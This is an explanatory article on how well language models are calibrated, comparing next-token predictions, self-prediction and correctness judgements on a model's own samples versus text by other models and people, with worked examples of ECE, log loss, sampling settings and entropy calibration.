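# How well calibrated language models are about their own outputs, compared with text by other models and by people

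## What calibration means and what a model can be asked to predict

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events occur, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their users often need to know how far to trust an answer. Models also process text they produced themselves, since each reply in a conversation becomes part of the input for the next. Whether a model's probabilities are more reliable on its own text than on text by another model or a person depends on what the model has to predict and on what the prompt indicates about the author.

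### How a model assigns probabilities and writes text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. To generate text by sampling, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

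Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the next token is drawn. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

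The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely tokens have higher surprise. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. Log loss is the average surprise of the tokens that actually appear in a given text. For the three tokens above, the entropy at temperature 1 is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the next token in the text is the one with a probability of 0.2, its surprise is 1.61 nats.

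*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes two uses of temperature. Users of language models set it by hand to make the output more or less random. Engineers also fit it to labelled data to correct a model that is overconfident or underconfident. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss. At that temperature, the average log loss implied by the model's own probabilities equals its actual average log loss on the data.

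A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a large body of text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training it on demonstrations of good replies, on people's preferences between replies, or with rewards for correct results. The post-trained model still continues a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, stresses in its guide *Chat templates*. A chat template inserts special tokens into that sequence to mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Post-training typically adjusts the model only on the assistant's turns (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*), whereas a base model is not specialised for any turn.

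### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

The usual formal definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. According to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1:

P(prediction is correct, given that confidence is p) = p

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for example, should be correct. Calibration is defined over groups of predictions, so one wrong prediction at 80% is not evidence of bad calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the choice of group also matters, and defines calibration relative to a particular set of questions. A model could be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on arithmetic. Similarly, good calibration on its own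 text would not imply good calibration on text by people.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

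The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Here is the calculation for ten invented predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
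|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.21. This total doesn't show the direction of the errors, though the model is overconfident in the first and third rows and slightly underconfident in the second.

The ECE also depends on the bins. With all ten predictions in one bin, the average confidence is 0.67, the accuracy is 0.50 and the ECE falls to 0.17, because the underconfident row cancels part of the overconfidence. With one prediction per bin, the ECE rises to 0.39, because the accuracy of a single answer is either 0 or 1 and can't match a confidence of 0.6. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. On multiple-choice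 questions, that paper counts only the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, while *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) counts the confidence in every option. Comparisons of ECE are therefore unreliable between studies and safer within one.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the ten predictions score 0.24. A model that gave 50% to each of the same ten answers would have an ECE of zero, because half of them are correct, but its Brier score would be 0.25, slightly worse. The first model scores better because it has some ability to discriminate between correct and wrong answers (its AUROC is 0.68). *Teaching models to express their uncertainty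 in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes the Brier score as combining calibration with sharpness, so a perfectly calibrated model can still score above zero.

### The next token, the model's own response, and the correct answer

All these measures need an event that either happens or does not. For language models, researchers use three kinds of event.

The simplest thing to ask a model to predict is the next token. The model reads a text up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the outcome is the token that comes next in the text. The text can be a sample from the model (its own text, which papers also call on-policy text) or something that another model or a person wrote.

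A model can also forecast its own response to a prompt that it is not currently answering, which is called self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical prompt to a model and ask about one property of the reply it would give. For example, they ask what the second character of its reply would be if it were asked to complete "Early in 1931, the". They then give the model that prompt in a separate conversation. It replies "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct forecast was "i". Asking for the whole reply would be too easy, because the model could ignore the hypothetical framing and just answer the prompt.

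In the third case, the model predicts whether an answer is correct. The outcome is a fact about the world, even if the model proposed the answer itself, as Kadavath and colleagues emphasise. In self-prediction, the outcome is the model's own response, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer can predict its response perfectly.

A model can be well calibrated on two of the three and badly calibrated on the third. Suppose a user asks a hypothetical model for the capital of Australia many times at temperature 1, and it answers "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. Suppose it also behaves this way on many similar questions, where the best-known city is not the capital. If each city name is one token, the model's next-token probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, which match its own samples. If a user asks whether its answer would begin with an "S", it might give 70%, which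 is also right. But if it then gives a 95% chance that "Sydney" is correct, and does the same for the wrong city in all the other questions, it is very badly calibrated on correctness, because none of those answers is correct.

How well a model's next-token probabilities are calibrated depends on who wrote the text. A model that gives Canberra a probability of only 0.3 after "The capital of Australia is" will continue with Canberra in about 30% of its own samples, so the probability fits those samples. It fits reference books written by people badly, because the name that follows in them is almost always Canberra.

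### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

A model's confidence that its answer is correct can also be measured in different ways. Lin and colleagues compare three, using arithmetic problems such as 952 − 55, to which the model answers 897.

One measure of a model's confidence is the token probability, the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and it measures uncertainty about wording as well as about the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each version may have a low probability even if the model almost always names Paris. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many replies, group them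 by meaning and use the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. In the format of Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the researchers record the probability the model gives each option. The proposed answer can come from any source, so P(True) is convenient for comparing how a model judges its own answers with how it judges answers written by others.

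The third reading is stated confidence, which the model writes out as a percentage or a phrase. It works with any model that produces text, including those whose developers do not disclose token probabilities. Phrases must be converted to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use seven phrases, spaced evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. The model generates the statement token by token, so its next-token probabilities give how likely it is to write "90%", not how many of the answers it labels "90%" are correct.

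These readings can differ for the same answer, and post-training, which tends to damage calibration, can affect them differently. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the target and the reading.

### Provenance, attribution and role

"The model's own answer" can mean several things. Suppose a developer asks Google's Gemini for the capital of Australia and pastes the reply into a conversation with Anthropic's Claude, in the assistant's turn. The user then asks, "How sure are you that your answer is correct?" Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude.

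The answer's provenance (who actually produced it) is Gemini. Its role (its place in the chat) is the assistant's turn. Its attribution (who produced it, as stated or implied in the prompt) is Claude, because the user calls it "your answer". The developer could change only the attribution by rewording the last message to "Another model wrote that answer. How likely is it to be correct?" Moving the answer into the user's message would change its role.

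The effect of a text's provenance is harder to isolate. A model receives only tokens, and Kadavath and colleagues note that it typically has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it produced from those a third party produced. If Claude and Gemini write exactly the same words, the inputs are identical and so are the probabilities the model assigns. Provenance can therefore make a difference only through the wording, such as the style or the mistakes a text contains. An experiment on provenance has to compare different texts, and the researchers must rule out that one set was simply easier to predict or judge.

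Experiments on role and attribution can be tighter because the text can stay fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, place one message in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message (which holds the developer's instructions), and the message need not be the model's own. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, change only the role of a wrong claim and keep its text identical to the byte. Asvin G. and Lindsey vary provenance and role in a grid. They have a model read replies by itself and by four other models to the same 20 prompts, in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and with no chat template at all. One test in *Style, Not Self* (2026) varies provenance without attribution by having a model choose the better of two pieces of code, one of them its own, with no information about who wrote them.

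Some designs change two things at once. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues move an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn, and their percentage prompts also change "your answer" to "the answer". They insert each of the four multiple-choice options in turn, including options the model would never have picked. The comparison therefore concerns role and attribution, although the paper's title refers to models' "own responses". Binder and colleagues train a second model to predict a first model's behaviour, which is cross-prediction, but their prompts address the second model as "you" and so falsely attribute the first model's behaviour to it.

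## Why next-token predictions on a model's own samples are calibrated by construction

Next-token predictions are the only one of a model's three kinds of prediction that are guaranteed to be calibrated, and only on the model's own text. If a text is sampled from a model at temperature 1 and the model later rereads it in the same context, tokens it gives a 70% probability appear 70% of the time. This is true however good or bad the model is, because the probabilities it assigns on rereading are the ones used to sample the text. Similarly, a forecaster who announced a 70% chance of rain would be calibrated if the weather were then decided by spinning a wheel with 70% of its face marked "rain".

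### The argument, premise by premise

The argument needs three premises:

1. At every position, the software draws the next token from the model's own probabilities at temperature 1, with no other adjustment.
2. When the model rereads the text, everything before that position is the same as it was during generation, including the system message and the chat template.
3. The model itself is the same, so identical input gives identical probabilities.

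Write c for the context at some position and p(v | c) for the probability the model gives to token v in that context. By the sampling premise, the chance that v comes next is exactly p(v | c). By the other two, the model assigns v the same probability when it rereads the text. Now collect, from many sampled texts, every position where the model's most likely token has a probability of r. At each of them the chance that this token comes next is r, so the chance over the whole collection is also r:

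P(the token comes next, given that its probability is r) = r

This is the usual definition of calibration, with "the token comes next" in place of "the prediction is correct". The same reasoning works for the second most likely token, or any other, as long as the choice of token doesn't depend on what came next. It also works when the text is false, nonsensical or ungrammatical.

Tokens in a text are not independent, since each one changes the context for those after it, but the argument still holds. The error of each prediction is the outcome (1 if the token appears, 0 if not) minus the token's probability. The expected error is zero whatever came earlier, so positive and negative errors tend to cancel over a long text, though they may not over a short one. Across 1,000 positions where the model gives a token a probability of 0.7, the share where that token appears is typically within about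 1.4 percentage points of 70%, but across ten positions the typical deviation is about 14 points. Measured ECE will therefore be somewhat above zero even on a model's own text.

### Log loss on own text and on another author's

The same premises fix the log loss. If the model draws the next token from p, the expected surprise is

Σ p(v) × (−log p(v))

which is the definition of the model's entropy. On its own text, then, a model is on average exactly as surprised as it expects to be. Asvin G. and Lindsey use this fact to decide when a token counts as unusually surprising: they subtract the entropy from the token's surprise, and on the model's own text the difference averages zero.

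Suppose instead that another author chooses the token, with probabilities q. The expected surprise becomes

Σ q(v) × (−log p(v)) = H(q) + Σ q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v))

H(q) is the author's entropy, the loss that even a perfect predictor of this author would have. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the author's probabilities to the model's. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, use this divergence as their measure of how far a model falls short of the best possible predictor of a language. The divergence is zero on a model's own samples, so no other predictor that sees only the same context could have a lower expected loss on them.

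### A two-token example

Suppose a model gives "tea" a 70% chance of being the next token and "coffee" 30%. The entropy of this prediction is 0.611 nats. The table shows what happens when different authors choose the token many times and the model scores their choices with these same probabilities. Losses are in nats, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Who chooses the token | Share of "tea" | Author's entropy | Divergence | Model's log loss |
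|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model at temperature 1 | 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| A writer who picks each token half the time | 50% | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.780 |
| The model at temperature 0.5 | 84.5% | 0.432 | 0.057 | 0.488 |
| A writer who always picks "tea" | 100% | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

On its own samples at temperature 1, the model's loss equals its entropy. On text by the writer who picks evenly, the loss is higher than the entropy and the "70%" token appears only half the time, so the model is overconfident. At temperature 0.5, the model samples "tea" with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%, so its unadjusted prediction of 70% is underconfident even though the model wrote the text.

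A model's own text is the easiest case for calibration, but it doesn't necessarily give the lowest log loss. In the table, the loss is lowest for the writer who always picks "tea", even though the model's 70% probability for "tea" is far too low for that writer.

Real models show the same pattern. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that the average surprise of a long sampled text converges to the average entropy along it. Their proof allows each token to depend on all the earlier ones and requires only a limit on how surprising a single token can be. In every text they plotted from two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprise stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy. This held even when the text was repetitive or ungrammatical, as some of the longest were.

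Llama's average surprise was several standard deviations above its entropy on an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, but several below on excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*. Llama had memorised both books. Its entropy on the *Alice* excerpt averaged only 0.11 bits (0.08 nats) per token, and its average surprise was even lower, because the entropy included the small probability Llama gave at each step to tokens that would depart from the book, and those tokens never appeared in the excerpt.

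### What breaks the guarantee

Most text that people would call a model's own fails at least one of the premises, most often because of sampling settings. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) write in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that developers routinely lower the temperature or truncate the probabilities, because suppressing unlikely tokens improves the quality of the text, though it reduces diversity. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p sampling drops tokens that are too improbable relative to the most likely one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, top-k sampling with k = 2 draws the first two with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22 and never draws the third, even though the model gives it 10%.

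The predictions are calibrated again if the software applies the same sampling setting to the probabilities when the model rereads the text. Mudireddy and colleagues did this by sampling from the 100 most likely tokens and computing surprise and entropy from the same truncated probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the adjusted prediction for "tea" would be 84.5%, which matches the samples.

Selecting samples by their content is harder to undo, because one would have to know how the selector chose. Suppose a developer draws two one-word replies from the tea-and-coffee model and keeps "coffee" if either reply is "coffee". "Coffee" then appears 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), although the model gives it a probability of 30% and sampled every word at temperature 1. Something similar happens when a user regenerates a reply until a good one appears, or when a company publishes only its model's best work.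 Picking a sample at random would not distort the frequencies.

Changing the context breaks the guarantee even if the sampling is unchanged. If a system message asks for French and the model rereads its French reply without that message, it will give the first French word a low probability. Moving a reply from the assistant's turn to the user's turn can also change the probabilities, since the tokens that mark the turn are part of the input. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write text under one of eight personas, set by the system message, and read it under the same persona or a different one. The entropy of its predictions was lowest when the personas matched. Entropy measures confidence rather than calibration, but the result confirms that the model's predictions on the same text change with the instructions around it.

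Reasoning models have a less obvious version of this problem. They write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and the software may delete it afterwards. DeepSeek, for example, leaves its deepseek-reasoner model's reasoning from earlier rounds out of the context for the next one. Suppose a model gives the right product of two large numbers a 60% probability when it answers at once, and 98% after working through the multiplication. If it later processes its answers without the reasoning, it gives the right product a probability of only 60%, even though 98% of those answers contain it.

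Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same kind of deletion for Claude, but whether earlier reasoning is deleted now depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6 and Haiku models from 5.5 keep the reasoning from all turns by default. Keeping the reasoning does not make the context identical if something earlier has changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on some Claude models, each block of reasoning is tied to the system message, the tools and every message before it, which is close to what the premise of an identical context requires.

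The guarantee doesn't cover the results that enter a model's context when it runs a search or opens a file, because a search engine or another person wrote them. It does cover the tokens the model writes afterwards, since the model samples them with the results in its context, but it no longer covers them if the software later removes the results to save space. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, work in contexts where their own text alternates with large amounts of tool output. A calibration figure for a whole agent transcript would mix predictions on both kinds of text.

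Longer generations do not by themselves make a model less calibrated on its own samples. Braverman and colleagues found that the entropy of next-token predictions drifts upwards as generations grow longer, but on the model's own samples the expected surprisal rises with it.

### How exactly the same model

The assumption that the same model generates and scores the text is only approximately true in practice. Companies often generate text with one program, an inference engine, and compute probabilities for training with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even with the same weights, the two programs can give the same token different probabilities because they do arithmetic in a different order and round at different precision.

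In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average gap of only 0.0008 nats of KL divergence per token for a standard engine, about a hundredth of the divergence for the writer who picks "tea" and "coffee" evenly. The gap grows if the engine stores its numbers with fewer bits or runs a slightly older version of the model. Errors on single tokens can also be large even when the average is small. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a few tokens whose probabilities differed by close to 1.0, the largest difference possible.

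A gap of 0.0008 nats hardly matters for measuring calibration, but it can matter for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own replies and makes the tokens of rewarded replies more likely. If every reply received the same reward, the updates should cancel on average, because the update to each token's logit is proportional to the outcome minus the probability, the same score that averages zero in the calibration argument. Yu and colleagues explain that this holds only if the replies are sampled exactly as the model would sample them. Otherwise a net update remains, whatever the reward. In their experiments, one reinforcement learning method broke down at about 12 times the standard engine's mismatch, and another at about 60 times.

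### Whether the result is trivial

An untrained model also passes this test. If it gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, its samples are strings of random word fragments, but its entropy and its log loss on those samples are both about 10.8 nats. Cao and colleagues show why every model passes. They rewrite the definition of calibration to compare two averages, one over real outcomes and one over outcomes sampled from the model. If the real outcomes are also samples from the model, the two averages are the same.

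The objection is correct, so good calibration on a model's own text is no evidence that the model is accurate, recognises its own writing or has any insight into itself. By the arithmetic, the next-token predictions of any imperfect model of human writing should be better calibrated on its own samples than on text by people.

The guaranteed result is still useful as a check, because if a long text clearly fails it, one of the premises is false. The text may come from another author, or the software may have changed the temperature or the context. Mudireddy and colleagues propose a detector based on this check. It attributes a text to a model if the text's average surprise is at most three standard deviations above the entropy. In their examples, about 1,000 tokens were enough to distinguish Llama's text from the magazine article and the o1 Pro text.

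Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a related result, that a forecaster with coherent probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule, must expect to be well calibrated. Dawid considered this destructive for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters have good reason to doubt their own calibration. Weather records can show that such a forecaster is miscalibrated, but a language model's own samples can suggest this about the model only by chance in a short text, because they are drawn from the probabilities it predicts.

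### Truth, stated percentages and forecasts made in advance

The guarantee applies to which token comes next, not to whether the resulting sentence is true, so a model that usually names Sydney as Australia's capital can still be calibrated on its own samples. Calibration about whether answers are correct needs another explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to training on real text, and predict that base models will be calibrated in this way when they can easily predict the distribution of their own answers before responding.

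For a stated percentage, the guarantee covers only how often the model writes it, and models are often overconfident in their own answers.

The guarantee also does not cover forecasts that a model makes before the text exists. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, and includes a caveat in 90% of the "Yes" replies and 20% of the "No" replies. The chance of a caveat is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Anyone could estimate this by sampling many replies. But if a user asks the model for the figure in advance, the model generates its answer as new text, and nothing in the sampling procedure ensures that this answer will be close to 69%.

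Even a correct advance forecast can look badly calibrated within a single reply. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the conditions under which a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. The forecaster always expects this if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, the events generally have to be independent. A model predicting the next token gets the feedback because it reads every earlier token first. Suppose a model will write a 100-sentence reply entirely in English with a probability of 70%, and otherwise entirely in French. An advance forecast of 70% English is right for every sentence, yet in any one reply either all 100 sentences are in English or none are. If the model instead forecasts as it reads, its forecast for the rest of the reply moves close to 100% or 0% after the first few words.

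## Next-token predictions on text written by people

The guarantee for a model's own samples does not extend to text written by people, because the writer, rather than the model, chooses the next token. Base models are still often well calibrated on such text, because people wrote most of their training data and training reduces log loss, which penalises miscalibration on that data.

### How log loss rewards calibration

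A model's log loss on human text is lowest when its probabilities match the writers', and a model that reached this minimum would be calibrated on its training text. Real models don't reach it, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its predictions would reduce the loss by much.

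If the tokens a model gives a 70% probability appear only 60% of the time in its training text, its log loss on whether such a token appears is 0.6 × (−log 0.7) + 0.4 × (−log 0.3), or 0.696 nats. Changing every 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues call such improvements "easy wins", and prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that training finds the easy wins.

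In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply a version of the argument to whole texts. They take every text whose probability under the model is above some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities to add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is the share of the model's own samples above the threshold minus the share of training texts above it. If the two shares differ, another value of s gives a lower loss. A model flexible enough to learn the rescaling should therefore end up with nearly equal shares. This property is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold.

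According to *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), larger models and longer training improve calibration, though less on ordinary text than on tasks such as generating facts. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on example instructions and replies, makes calibration worse.

### Text unlike the training data

The argument applies only to the body of text on which training lowered the loss. Suppose 99% of a model's training text is news and 1% is poetry, and tokens it assigns a 70% probability appear 70.3% of the time in news but 40% of the time in poetry. The model is calibrated on the whole collection but badly overconfident on poetry. Training pushes it only weakly to treat poetry differently, because correcting the error completely would lower the average loss on these predictions by only about 0.002 nats. Training does not directly push the model to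 correct such errors on kinds of text that are missing from the training data.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested models on sentences that imply the right probabilities. In one, Tommy blindly takes a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles. OpenAI's gpt-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when about 50% would be right. The smaller gpt-4o-mini often picked the colour that came first in the sentence, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the one that came second, whatever the numbers were.

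These results don't cleanly test the effect of log loss. The OpenAI models are post-trained, and Lovering and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduces entropy too much. Log loss also rewards a model for matching how often writers continue such a sentence with "red", which may differ from the probability of drawing red from the bag.

Training on suitable data improves calibration. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models on artificial prompts that asked for random draws from mathematical distributions. The models' samples then followed the requested probabilities more closely, even for types of distribution that were not in the training data. However, some models became worse at arithmetic.

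### The next words people give

Most contexts in a training text occur only once, so a model sees the word one writer chose and not the words others might have chosen. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, tested whether models still reproduce the variety in people's word choices. They used the Provo Corpus, which has 55 English passages of about 50 words each, from sources such as news, fiction and science. For each of 2,687 openings of these passages, about 40 people had suggested the next word. The share of people who suggested a word estimates its probability.

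Ilia and Aziz drew 1,000 next words per opening from GPT-2 Small. They also drew 40 per opening from BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, for 669 of the openings, and from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for 500. They compared each model with people by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each word's probability for people and for the model. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if people and the model have no words in common. If people split evenly between "tea" and "coffee" and a model gives them 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2.

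Small groups of people differ by chance. To allow for this, the researchers split the respondents to each opening into two halves and measured the distance between the halves. They also computed an expected calibration error (ECE) by checking how often each predictor's most likely word was the one the author had written.

| Predictor | ECE against the author's word | Average distance from people's suggestions |
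|---|---|---|
| Half of the respondents | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 trained further on Provo passages | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 at temperature 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 times for a word | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.10 | 0.82 |

All the models were further from people than people were from each other. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's predictions with human ones before its distances looked like those between people. The true gap is probably larger, because the comparison between halves of the human responses uses fewer responses and so is noisier. GPT-2 did worst where many different words could follow, and much better where few could, such as when the next word had to complete a phrase like "depend on".

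GPT-2 is very well calibrated by ECE, though, and better calibrated than the respondents. The two results are compatible because ECE averages over contexts. Suppose everyone continues one opening with "tea", and only 40% of people do so for another. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 70% for both openings is calibrated over the two together, but off by 30 percentage points on each. The usual form of ECE also leaves out every token except the one the model rates most likely, as *Full-ECE* (2024) points out, although sampling can draw any of them.

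GPT-2's ECE of 0.02 is direct evidence that a base model can be calibrated, on average, on text by people. Ilia and Aziz advise researchers not to rely on ECE for models that generate text. That is good advice for their question, which is about variety within one context, but log loss trains a model to predict what authors wrote, not what readers would guess.

Later studies used a larger collection of 3,085 unfinished sentences, with at least 100 responses to each. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, found that three kinds of model gave people's answers too little probability. People most often completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive", GPT-2 with "bee", and Pythia, a family of open base models, with "swarm". A small Pythia model ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time.

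Jacobs and Grobol (2026) found in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* that larger Pythia models match people's word choices better. The best model, with 2.8 billion parameters, still gave a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people chose. Part of this gap may come from the task, since people tend to finish the sentence, while a model may continue it with an adjective such as "black". Jacobs and Grobol therefore also rescaled the model's probabilities over only the words that people had given. The model still gave most of these words too little probability, though perhaps slightly too much to the most popular ones.

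Human guesses are a coarse measure, because 100 people can't show whether a word has a probability of 0.1% or 0.01%. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) presents evidence that this is one reason model probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than human guesses do. None of these comparisons includes a recent large model, so they don't show how big the gap is now.

### Entropy calibration

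In all these tests the model predicts a single word after a passage by a person. When it writes a long text, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens. Braverman and colleagues introduced a measure for this case in 2019, now called entropy calibration. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy on its own generations equals its log loss on human text:

average of −log p(text) over the model's samples = average of −log p(text) over human texts

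Both sides use the model's probabilities p and differ only in who wrote the text. The left side is the model's entropy, which equals its expected surprisal on its own samples. If the left side is larger, the generations are more random than the model's performance on human text justifies, and they tend to be incoherent. If it is smaller, they tend to be repetitive.

Braverman and colleagues reported perplexity, the exponential of the log loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations, equivalent to log losses of 3.17 and 4.11 nats per token. Three other models, two of which had an older design, also had higher perplexity on their own text than on human text.

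Cao and colleagues tested whether larger models do better. They used models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia) with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. The texts were Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit forum and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 of each. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text, along with the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and continued it up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers compared the model's entropy at each position with its log loss at the same position in human text.

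The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. The entropy of the base models' generations started close to that loss and then rose, so the gap between the two grew with length. On prose, the gap grew about as fast for large models as for small ones.

Cao and colleagues modelled calibration error as proportional to a power of model size. The fitted scaling exponent was about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. At these rates, a model ten times larger would have about 11% less error on prose and 50% less on code.

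The method may slightly inflate the entropies, because the researchers generated text with the original models but computed its probabilities with compressed versions that store numbers in 4 bits. This mismatch is unlikely to explain a gap that starts near zero and widens over hundreds of tokens.

Post-training changes the direction of the error. In most families, instruction-tuned models had lower entropy on their own text and higher log loss on human text than their base models, and the largest instruction-tuned models had entropy that was too low. This helps explain how assistants can write long, coherent replies even though their base models drift. Llama 3 was an exception because instruction tuning increased its calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect a tokenization problem. Like instruction tuning, lowering a base model's temperature reduced entropy and raised log loss.

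### How errors accumulate

The usual explanation for rising entropy is that small errors build up as a model writes:

1. In training, the model always predicts the next token of a real text, so everything before that token is human writing.
2. Human language contains a very large number of rare words and phrases. The model has seen many of them only once or twice, but must give them some probability.
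3. In generation, the software occasionally draws a rare token in a place where a person would not have used it.
4. That token becomes part of the context, which is now unlike anything in the training text.
5. The model's predictions in an unfamiliar context are more spread out, so another odd token becomes more likely.

Cao and colleagues turned this into a simple mathematical model. At each step there is a small chance of drawing a token that appeared exactly once in training, and after that the entropy is higher for the rest of the text. The expected entropy therefore rises with the text's length, at a rate set by that chance.

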